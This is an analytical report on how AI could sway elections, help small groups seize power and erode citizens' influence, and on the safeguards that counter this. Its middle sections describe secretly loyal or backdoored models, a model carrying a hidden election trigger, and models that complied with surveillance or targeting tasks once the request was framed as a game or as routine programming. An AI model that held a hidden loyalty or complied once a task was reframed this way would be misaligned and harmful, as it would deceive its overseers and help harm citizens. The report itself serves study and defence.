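| Share that lasts | 36% (after a month) | 0.29 | 100% (a conversation just before voting) | 0.80 |
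| Reach | 0.9% (the paid Meta trial) | 0.04 | 50% (every adult who uses a chatbot) | 2.0 |

Reach matters most. Varying it across its range changes the result more than fiftyfold, while varying either of the other two changes it less than threefold. Under this model, better persistence can raise the base result by a factor of 2.5 at most, because no more than 100% of an effect can last. Reach could rise by a factor of 12.5 before it included everyone.

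The result is about 8 points with all three terms at their high values and 0.02 points with all three at their low values. The high figure is a poor prediction because the terms are not independent. The covert experiment reached about half of its group, but partly by using brief remarks that had far less effect than an open conversation. People who seek out political conversations may also hold firmer opinions than average.

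The 10-point figure comes from policy issues. For a well-known presidential candidate, the American experiment found an effect of 3.9 points on likely Trump voters, about a third of which lasted a month. With these numbers, the same calculation gives only 0.1 points. The net effect could be even smaller if the rival candidate's chatbot reaches the same voters. Average support can also shift without votes shifting by the same amount.

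### Counting reach only once

Some measured effects already account for reach. The covert experiment's main result, 0.034 standard deviations, is an intention-to-treat effect, which means it is an average over everyone assigned to the biased chatbot, including those who never encountered its argument. Dividing it by the 51-percentage-point rise in exposure gave an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people reached.

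To project the result to an electorate in which 20% of voters use such a chatbot, a researcher can start from either figure:

0.034 × 0.20 ≈ 0.007 standard deviations

0.07 × 0.51 × 0.20 ≈ 0.007 standard deviations

Multiplying 0.034 by both 0.51 and 0.20 would count the unreached users twice and roughly halve the answer. Only the 0.20 belongs in the calculation, because it describes who uses the service, while the 0.51 describes what happened to people who already used it. Adjusting for persistence can cause the same mistake, because the researchers measured opinions at the end of eight weeks, when the effect of the early conversations had already had time to fade.

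### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues give three reasons to expect limits. Companies may be unable to keep increasing training compute. According to some theories of communication, there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. Perhaps most importantly, in their view, people may not want long and demanding political conversations outside a paid survey.

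Their findings about information suggest that reading speed also limits persuasion. Among models post-trained by their developers, the number of checkable claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion. The most persuasive chatbot would make 22.5 claims in a conversation. If each additional claim adds 0.3 points, another 10 points would take about 33 more claims. The chatbot would then make about one claim every ten seconds in a nine-minute conversation, which few people could follow. This limit also fits the finding that AI lost its advantage over practised debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and length.

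The opposing case is that AGI would do things these trends don't measure. It could advise someone for years, learn which arguments work on them, and choose the best moment to make one. It might also find much better methods of post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the gain from their filter a lower bound, because it could choose only among replies written under the same instructions, not among different strategies.

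Labour costs could change even more abruptly. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in an influence operation and people do the rest. The same staff can run at most ten times as many operations, however fast the AI becomes. At 99%, the limit is 100 times. If AI does everything, staff numbers no longer limit the operation, though computing costs and platform defences still do. A steady improvement in ability could therefore cause a sudden jump in scale when AI takes over the last human task. An AGI could also help someone take power without persuading voters, in which case a limit on how persuasive AI can be would not protect an election.

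The case for a ceiling is much stronger for the effect of a single conversation than for reach and labour. Reading speed and the low returns to model size both support a ceiling on the effect of a conversation, but human psychology doesn't stop one company's agent from talking to most of the electorate. A projection to AGI should therefore vary reach and labour more widely than the effect of a conversation. It should also include the possibility that years of trust change that effect, since the experiments can't rule this out.

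### What a projection should state

A reader can judge a projection only if it gives its assumptions, its range, and a result that would prove it wrong. A projection for the 2028 US presidential election might look like this:

- Assumptions: a chatbot conversation moves support for a well-known candidate by 4 to 8 points, a third of this lasts until the vote, 8% to 20% of voters have such a conversation, and the rival campaign doesn't respond.
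- Range: average support moves by 0.1 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale.
- Refuting result: a large field experiment finds that a chatbot's ordinary users move by more than 2.7 points on average a month later, or a reliable survey finds that well over 20% of voters have had such conversations.

The 2.7 points are a third of the highest assumed effect. An experiment that found a smaller average shift would not alone refute the lower end of the range, because some assigned users might never have had a political conversation. The researchers would also have to record which users had one.

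The projection should include the names of the models behind its figures and a date for checking it, because one update could make the assumption about conversations outdated well before the election.

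## How AGI could help a small group take or keep power

A group that seizes power by force, or bends the law to hold on to it, doesn't have to change any voter's mind. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people do this. They are most concerned about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who would be closest to the strongest systems. Their argument has four premises:

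1. Cooperation: rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse.
2. Replacement: AI could do the work of so many soldiers and officials that their refusal would no longer stop anything.
3. Loyalty: whoever builds or controls an AI system could make it serve one person, openly or in secret.
4. Access: a few people could have exclusive use of the most capable systems.

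Not every coup would need all four. A president who can openly order the army's AI to obey would not need it to have a hidden loyalty, but an engineer at the company that supplies the AI would.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even if nobody plots to take power, governments could stop responding to citizens because they no longer depend on citizens' work and taxes.

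### People who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and troops entered the parliament building. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against the decree, and Yoon backed down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

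Civil servants can resist more quietly, by stalling, leaking and refusing to cooperate. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Maria Nagawa describes this resistance as a long-standing protection for democracy and warns that AI surveillance could root out the officials who practice it.

The need for cooperation limits rulers but doesn't make them democratic, since many dictators have found enough people willing to cooperate. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that the most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous rivals. Dictators therefore tend to appoint loyal but less able people, and govern badly as a result. AI that was both capable and obedient would remove this trade-off, so it could strengthen existing dictators as well as create new ones.

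### Replacing soldiers and officials

AI would not have to replace everyone. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 people, who decide independently and each have a 90% chance of obeying:

chance that all 20 obey: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

chance that all obey if AI replaces 15 of them: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

These figures are only illustrative. In reality one refusal can encourage others, and a ruler can sometimes dismiss whoever refuses.

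The second figure also assumes that the AI always obeys. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) gives some reason to take this assumption seriously. The company, which evaluates AI models, gave several of them drone and satellite images and asked them to pick out people and targets. The models usually did so, often choosing civilians, and some continued after seeing images of casualties. Models that refused at first complied when the researchers made the task look like a game. Unlike a soldier in the street, who can see that a crowd is real, an AI that receives only images and instructions depends on what its operator tells it.

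Finding people in images is a small part of controlling a city. Armed forces also need fuel, spare parts and repairs, which Vals AI's test doesn't cover. A quick coup might need only the supplies an army already has, but staying in power for years would take either a largely automated supply chain or many cooperative workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate their defences to keep up with rivals. If so, an automated force could exist before anyone planned to misuse it.

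Governments have also announced large plans for AI in civilian work. Gunitsky reports that the United Arab Emirates plans for AI agents to take over half of federal government operations within two years, and that a Russian minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials. Neither government has shown that it can do this. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even AGI is no guarantee of a bureaucracy without people.

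Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier object more specifically that somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and that a ruler can't easily judge this work. The engineers could delay an alert during a revolt or change what the ruler sees, so automation makes the ruler depend on a few people instead of many. An AGI that could maintain itself would weaken this objection, though Gunitsky doubts that such systems are coming soon. Even if rulers still depend on a few engineers, that wouldn't guarantee democracy, because the engineers could hand power to another dictator as easily as they could protect an election.

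Surveillance has limits as well. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that seeing is not enforcing, because the people who make the arrests can still shirk or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds the problem of mistakes: a system that flags people too readily creates a backlash, and one that flags too few misses real threats. Suppose that a city of ten million contains 1,000 protest organisers, and that a system identifies 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

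organisers flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

other people flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Arresting everyone the system flags would take a large police force and might well start the protest it was meant to prevent. More accurate AI would reduce this problem. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, the system would flag only about 1,000 innocent people, roughly one for each organiser.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

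Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar distinguish AI that openly obeys one leader from AI that is secretly loyal to someone. Other people can object to an openly loyal system before the army installs it. A secretly loyal one could pass every inspection and work normally for years, then help the person it serves take power. If AI systems design their successors, they could build the same loyalty into them.

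Researchers have demonstrated part of this. The sprint project with the election trigger made a model's hidden behaviour depend on a political event. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained similar models and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and that it was most persistent in the largest models.

These models connected a fixed cue to a fixed type of behaviour. A secretly loyal AI would have a much harder task, because it would need to recognise many different situations in which its master could gain, choose something useful to do, and hide its reasons from everyone else. Current demonstrations do not show that anyone can train an AI to do this reliably. But AGI would by definition have this kind of judgement, so failing to build a convincing secret loyalty today would be only weak evidence about later systems.

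Inspectors can find some hidden aims in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A legislature that buys AI through an ordinary subscription would have only the fourth team's level of access.

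### Exclusive access

A plotter gains much less from powerful AI if everyone else has it too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, rival companies, opposition parties and foreign governments could use similar systems to detect a plot or defend against it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that one developer could pull ahead if AI took over AI research. How much a lead matters depends on how fast the technology improves. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of task that models can complete, compared with its earlier estimate of seven months, a six-month lead is worth:

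2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2 times the task length

2^(6 ÷ 7) ≈ 1.8 times the task length

Neither figure measures political or military power. Still, they show why an unchanged lead in months could become more dangerous as progress speeds up.

Two groups can also have very unequal access to the same model. A company's leaders could run it without safeguards, change its training and give it far more computing power than any customer can afford. Governments can also restrict access. Gunitsky notes that in June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. This shows how quickly an official decision can take the strongest systems away from the public, though it is not an example of anyone seizing power.

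Rivals make a coup harder, especially if several have comparable AI. But they protect democracy only if they notice the plot in time and want to stop it. A rival company might prefer to make a deal with the new government.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep a government working for them. They do so explicitly through voting and other public input, and implicitly because states need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This need gave governments a reason to fund schools and extend political rights, and it limits how badly even a dictatorship can treat its population.

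If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves from AI profits instead of taxes on wages, and use machines instead of soldiers. They would then have less to lose by ignoring the public. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft their laws and interpret the results, until few people understood the decisions well enough to dispute them. Companies that profited from automation could also spend those profits lobbying for more of it. Each step might make sense to the people taking it, and services could even improve for a while.

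The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the state's source of income. However, Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials. AI could remove all of these dependencies at once, which no country has experienced.

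Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues make a more modest version of the claim in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*. They argue that citizens can lose leverage long before AI does everything, because it replaces some of their labour, thinking and political participation at the same time. They think this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted. They also warn that a government that buys its AI from a private developer gives the developer some authority over public values, since the company decides what the model will and won't do.

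*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. The criticism is fair, but it applies mostly to the extreme scenarios in which people lose all influence. A partial loss of influence only requires AI to become cheaper than people in many important jobs, even if progress then stops.

As a useful early test, researchers could compare countries or regions where taxes on wages shrink as a share of public revenue, and see whether governments there become less responsive to voters. But the effect of AI would be hard to separate from other economic changes, and political rights might take decades to change, so the danger could probably grow faster than this test could confirm it.

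### Slow institutions and legal resistance

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast it affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Those fields surely include the military, the courts and policing.

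China's Zero Trust system, for example, compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The technology apparently worked, but according to Gunitsky, the officials it watched pressured local governments, which began rolling it back in 2019.

This objection is strongest against predictions that governments will need few people within several years. It is weaker against the risk of a coup, because a ruler would not have to automate all of society. Automating a few military units, a surveillance agency and the offices that issue orders might be enough, and a leader can push through changes there that a hospital or school would resist for years. Slow adoption would delay gradual disempowerment but not necessarily prevent it, although a ten-year delay would give legislatures time to respond.

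Courts and laws are another obstacle. Judges can strike down an order, and officials who obey it risk prison if the coup fails. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models how an autocrat who wins office could get around this with steps that each follow the correct procedure but together weaken democratic limits. The autocrat can also keep trying new versions until one passes. For example, if each attempt has a 5% chance of surviving review and the attempts are independent:

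chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds: 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

AI would make it cheaper to draft the 30 versions. Judges might become more suspicious after the first few, which would lower the figure. A single successful step also rarely ends a democracy.

AI might strengthen the law by refusing illegal orders. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, points out that much would depend on how the developer turns the law into instructions for a model. Lawful orders can also concentrate power. For example, if a legislature gives the president emergency powers, orders that would otherwise be illegal may become legal.

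Citizens would have AI too. Steve Feldstein's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes how AI helps autocrats repress people faster and more cheaply, but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. How much it helps activists depends on whether they can still use good tools after a government starts restricting access, so the objection about resistance relies partly on the prediction that capable AI will stay widely available.

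### Do models help with illegitimate uses of power?

Researchers can already measure whether publicly available models refuse requests to help a small group take or keep power. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andy Hall, tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, including requests to plan mass surveillance and to weaken the independence of courts. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. But when Hall presented the work as routine programming, all five almost always complied, even though the political purpose was visible in the material.

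Other AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings. How often a model should refuse is also debatable. A request to improve a content moderation system could come from a censor or an ordinary office, and the model may lack the information to tell which. Hall therefore sees models' failure to recognise obvious cases as the more urgent problem.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on a wider range of requests, from office politics to government. It compared requests that would shift power in different ways with requests that models tend to refuse for unrelated reasons.

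| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Comparison requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

The models refused requests to help take power more often when the target was a whole society (41.3%) than when it was an individual (13.8%). They still gave at least some help with more than half of the requests aimed at a society.

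These rates don't measure how many coups the models would assist. Taking power from someone can be legitimate, as when an employee competes for the boss's job. Each request was also a single message that named no method, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A real plot would consist of thousands of tasks, some harmless on their own and others plainly violent.

A refusal rate of 41% also offers much less protection than an army in which 41% of soldiers refuse, because soldiers decide separately, while copies of one model tend to respond alike. A plotter who found a wording that worked could use it with every copy. The plotter could also choose the most compliant model. Average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across the 24 models.

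Martorell and colleagues found that models were more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This might slow down a chain of AI systems giving each other orders, if the agents identify themselves as AI.

A model that refuses more requests can be worse for democracy. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found that models often refuse to help people break rules, without considering whether the rules are just or the authority behind them is legitimate. After a coup, such a model could refuse to help people trying to restore the elected government.

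Developers can improve the scores. Hall reports in *Free Systems trains Claude directly* that Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on them than earlier versions. Training on a test makes later scores harder to interpret, because a model may learn to recognise these scenarios but not others. Hall wants to add new scenarios and keep them secret.

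### How much of a coup could researchers stage?

The compliance tests measure what an ordinary user can get from a public model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly about the people who control the model, and Hall acknowledges that the head of an AI company or a powerful official could get around any safeguard built into it. Even a perfect score on the tests would therefore do little to reduce that threat.

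Researchers could study how AI might help a small group keep power by running an exercise in an invented government. A few players would try to keep a president in office after a lost election, using AI agents to do the work of the ministries. Another group would attempt the same thing with human staff, some of whom could object, leak or stall. The exercise should run for several weeks so that the illegitimate purpose becomes clear only gradually. The organisers should keep the agents away from real government systems. The most informative result would be the smallest number of people who had to cooperate for the plan to work, with and without AI.

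The organisers could also plant a harmless hidden loyalty in one of the agents, such as a preference for a fictional supplier, and ask inspectors with different levels of access to find it. The test would show how much access inspectors need to find a simple loyalty, though its builders would know roughly what current inspection methods can detect.

If five players with AI could do what otherwise took 50 people, that would be good evidence that AI can replace people in office work. It would not show whether police would make the arrests, whether anyone could keep an automated force supplied, or how rival companies and foreign governments would respond.

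## Protections in AI models, on platforms and for voters

The head of an AI company may be able to switch off its models' safeguards, but most people who might misuse AI in an election are ordinary users. Developers can stop some of them at the deployment stage by making models refuse their requests. Platforms can keep harmful material from reaching voters, and voters can learn to resist it.

### Refusals

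Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and often run a second program, called a classifier, to detect signs of misuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests, such as writing misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Tests of refusals need legitimate requests because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless; on this test, it would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about one mistake.

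The models did worse when simulated users worked towards an influence operation over several messages. Sonnet responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 94%. A user who fails can also try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is:

at 90%: 1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65%

at 94%: 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

Refusals therefore protect much better when the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it disrupted influence operations and other kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. People it bans can still switch to another company's model.

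Models also refuse less often when they act as agents than when they chat. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in chat, but with 30% of openly malicious agent tasks, such as fraud and harassment. It had also become better at following the standing instructions a business sets before customers use the model. As a side effect, it cooperated 32% of the time when those instructions encouraged misuse, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

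Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human help. With their safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and a more advanced model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction. Testing the models both ways is useful because it measures the danger and the protection separately. It also gives a rough idea of what people could do with an equally capable model if they could remove its safeguards.

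### Limits on campaigning and persuasion

OpenAI restricts some political uses of its products, even honest ones. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterms, bans using the products to make campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The company also refuses political advertisements on its platform.

Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a campaign may, for example, ask ChatGPT to help with a speech that a person will deliver, or to summarise polling for its staff. It may not use OpenAI's products to write mass emails, decide which voter should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. Messages tailored to individual voters break the rules even if a person reviews each one. The systems that some campaigns used to text voters in 2026 would therefore break them if they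 ran on OpenAI's models.

Restricting scale makes sense, because AI adds most to an operation when it replaces many human writers. But while OpenAI can see the text a user drafts, it often can't see what the user does with it. For example, a campaign could ask for 200 short speeches and send them out as emails.

A campaign that OpenAI turns away can also try another company's model. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found no clear election policy at xAI in June. Meta's election statement covered AI content on its platforms but not safeguards in its own models. Anthropic says it had rules against targeted political campaigns before the 2024 elections and barred candidates from building chatbots that pretended to be them.

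Few models always refuse to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests from August 2025 in which four leading models tried to persuade users of controversial and conspiratorial claims almost every time, but did so less often on plainly harmful topics. In later tests, GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had got worse. These tests measure how often models try to persuade, so a model that tries less often could still be more persuasive when it does.

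### Checks for political bias

Refusals don't stop a company from biasing its own chatbot. Companies check for political bias by comparing a model's responses to prompts from different political sides. On Anthropic's test, a model would score badly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and questions so that others can repeat the test.

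However, a model can treat both sides equally without being equally accurate for both, and accuracy differed between the two sides in the candidate experiments. The tests also use openly political prompts, while the chatbot in the eight-week covert experiment made its political arguments in answers about jobs or money. To detect this, testers would have to ask thousands of ordinary questions and count how many answers contained a political argument.

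Tests for political bias can conflict with limits on persuasion. Bernard notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both mark a model down in their bias tests for refusing to discuss certain political topics. A chatbot that avoided politics would persuade fewer people but score worse on these tests.

The main weakness is that the company usually runs the test itself. A company that biased its chatbot on purpose would have no reason to publish the result, so outsiders need to repeat the tests throughout a campaign, using questions the company has not seen.

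### How developers classify the risk

In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it manages the most serious risks from its models. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

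OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, puts harmful manipulation back on a list of risks and gives election interference as an example. It sets three tiers of risk for cyberattacks and three for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

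OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence operations, whose danger depends on who runs them and how many people they reach. No test before release can show either. But monitoring for misuse would miss a model that became more persuasive by accident, as may have happened with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. A persuasion experiment before release would catch such a change.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold that it calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The definition includes no number, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. Google measures manipulation in experiments with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran those experiments, argue that simulated users can't replace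 human participants, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind.

xAI used a much weaker test. In a game called MakeMeSay, one AI has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword without guessing what it is. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games and Grok 4 won 13%. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, since it did badly at a particularly simple test. But Grok 4, which also lost most of its games, did persuade real people in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments. A poor score at tricking an AI into saying a word is therefore little reassurance about persuading voters.

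### Models that users can alter

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can download and run the models. A user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and nobody else sees what they ask it. Google acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back if someone later finds a danger.

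This matters especially for persuasion, because Hackenburg's team made even a model small enough to run on a laptop highly persuasive. The team that forged comments on student debt also used a downloadable model.

Open weights have benefits too, since outside researchers can examine the models and nobody can cut off access to them. Google's framework allows release when the benefits outweigh the risks. It also counts a new model as adding less risk if equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

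### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms can find coordinated accounts by comparing what they share. Suppose 1,000 posts circulate in a community and each account re-shares 20 of them. Two accounts choosing at random would have this many re-shares in common:

20 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4

Two accounts can have ten items in common by coincidence, even though the overlap looks suspicious. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a billion will occur around 500 times. Real people also share interests, which makes innocent overlap much more common than it would be if they chose at random. Platforms therefore need to look for larger groups and for patterns that last.

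An AI swarm can avoid repeating its wording more easily than it can hide which accounts promote one another. In the simulated Twitter experiment, the campaign's accounts mostly re-shared one another. An operator could tell the accounts to stop doing this to avoid detection, but they would then lose some of the reach that coordination gives them, so a detector can limit a campaign even if it catches no accounts.

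Schroeder and colleagues likewise aim to make manipulation more expensive rather than impossible. They want platforms to judge whether accounts are independent instead of whether their posts are true, which avoids having platforms decide what is politically true. They also propose optional "AI shields" that would label or hide posts from suspicious accounts, with a strictness level that users choose.

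Genuine movements are the hardest cases, because a thousand people who join a campaign on the same evening may share the same link within an hour, as a swarm would. Attackers can imitate these bursts and report real opponents as bots. If the platform is wrong about a suspicious post, limiting its spread does less damage than deleting the account. However, platforms may not try very hard to remove fake accounts, because these inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money.

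Schroeder and colleagues' riskiest proposal is to have AI agents post clearly labelled corrections when someone detects a swarm. They accept that a government could use such agents to suppress dissent, and would allow them only under independent oversight. Labels and better detection carry much less risk and should come first.

### Watermarks and signed records

Developers can mark AI images in two ways. Under a standard called C2PA, the AI tool attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made the file. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. The record can contain a lot of information, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern in the image itself. According to OpenAI, a watermark holds less information but can survive a screenshot. OpenAI now uses both methods and is testing a public website that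 checks images for them.

Bernard points out that a determined person can still strip these marks, as OpenAI's own guidance for the website admits. Someone can also use a tool that never adds any. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose half of the pictures people check are AI-made and no genuine picture has a mark. The chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made would be:

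if 80% of AI pictures have a readable mark: 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ 17%

if 30% of AI pictures have one: 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.50) ≈ 41%

So a checking tool should report "no mark found" and avoid any wording that suggests the picture is real.

A mark also protects only people who look for it. The Brennan Center found that most chatbots ignored provenance data when users asked about a picture. Platforms could read this data automatically and show a label. OpenAI's cartoon versions of election interference avoid this problem because voters can recognise a cartoon without checking anything. However, someone could use another tool to redraw the cartoon realistically.

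Signatures can also show that material is genuine. If a national broadcaster signed all its videos and platforms displayed the signature, a fake bulletin like the Irish one would lack it. Voters would have to know to expect a signature, and the broadcaster's signature would not help them verify footage from a witness's phone.

### One person, one account

Proof of personhood lets someone show that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. It deals with the number of accounts, whatever they post. A system might work like this:

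1. Enrolment: an issuer, such as a post office, checks that someone is a real person and has not enrolled before.
2. Blind signature: the person's phone creates a secret number and sends it in disguised form. The issuer signs it without seeing it, so it can't recognise the number later.
3. Proof: when the person opens an account, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a signed number, without revealing the number.
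4. Account code: the phone combines the secret number with the platform's name to make a code. The same person always gets the same code on one platform, which can therefore refuse a second account. Other platforms get different codes, so they can't work out that the accounts belong to one person.
5. Renewal: the proof expires, and the person has to confirm it again.

When each account requires proof that a person is behind it, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts needs 10,000 people to enrol, which makes a swarm much harder to build. If each person charges $20 to rent out their proof, the swarm would cost $200,000, which would stop a small group but not a government. The system also doesn't stop a person from using a very good chatbot to write the posts on their own account.

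Schroeder and colleagues warn that proof of personhood has serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents. Using fingerprints or eye scans instead would raise privacy risks, and thieves can take over verified accounts. Rules that require real names are worse, because dissidents and whistleblowers may depend on anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously.

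Choosing who issues the proof is also difficult. A government that is the only issuer could refuse to enrol its opponents. Several independent issuers would make this harder, but if five issuers don't compare their lists, one person can get five accounts. A strict system also makes mistakes harder to undo, since a person who is wrongly banned can't open another account. Optional verification seems better for general discussion. Platforms could show readers which accounts have proof and count only those accounts when ranking posts by popularity, while still letting everyone else post.

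### Polls and public consultations

Polls and consultations need a different kind of protection, because forged answers do harm by being counted. Instead of letting people volunteer, pollsters can draw addresses at random from a national list and post each household a code. An operator with 10,000 invented people then gains nothing, because none of them has an address on the list. Invitations by post cost more, and many people ignore them. Participants can also let a chatbot answer for them, though an operator would have trouble arranging this for many of the people invited.

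Government agencies can't limit a consultation to a random sample, because everyone has a right to comment. But they can contact a random sample of the people who supposedly wrote. If 20 senders all reply, the chance of finding at least one who did not write the comment is:

if 20% of comments are forged: 1 − 0.80²⁰ ≈ 99%

if 1% are forged: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A small check is therefore enough to reveal a large forgery but not a small one. Staff at the air-quality agency near Los Angeles did something similar when they contacted a few supposed senders. The check works for stolen names, but an operator who invents people can also invent email addresses and have an AI reply, so agencies should do at least some of the checks by post or telephone.

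OpenAI's rules forbid fake comments and fake voter letters, but they don't cover downloadable models. Agencies can reduce the reward for forgery by weighing the evidence in comments rather than treating their number as a measure of public opinion. A random survey would be a better way to measure how many people support a rule. Proof of personhood could prevent people from commenting many times, but requiring it would exclude people without documents, who may need the agency's services most.

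### Reliable answers about voting

A voter who hears that a polling station has closed needs to find out quickly whether that is true. OpenAI puts voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works directly into ChatGPT. Anthropic instead shows a banner linking to the nonprofit's TurboVote service. Google's ordinary search still showed no AI summaries for election queries in June 2026, according to Bernard.

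Anthropic also tested how often its models searched the web when asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95%. These rates do not show whether the models answered correctly. All these measures also depend on the voter asking a model.

### A short warning before a conversation

The best evidence on directly protecting voters comes from two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Each participant talked with a chatbot that tried to change their view. Beforehand, some read a short warning that AI can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can instruct it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may emphasise one side of an issue. The comparison group read no warning.

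In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured persuasion on a 100-point scale that combined four opinion questions with a choice of which charity should get $100. Warned participants were 1.81 points less persuaded than the others. In the second experiment, which covered 15 political questions, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.23 points, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A more specific warning, which also revealed which side the chatbot would argue, reduced it by 3.50 points. The two reductions were too similar to show that the extra detail helped.

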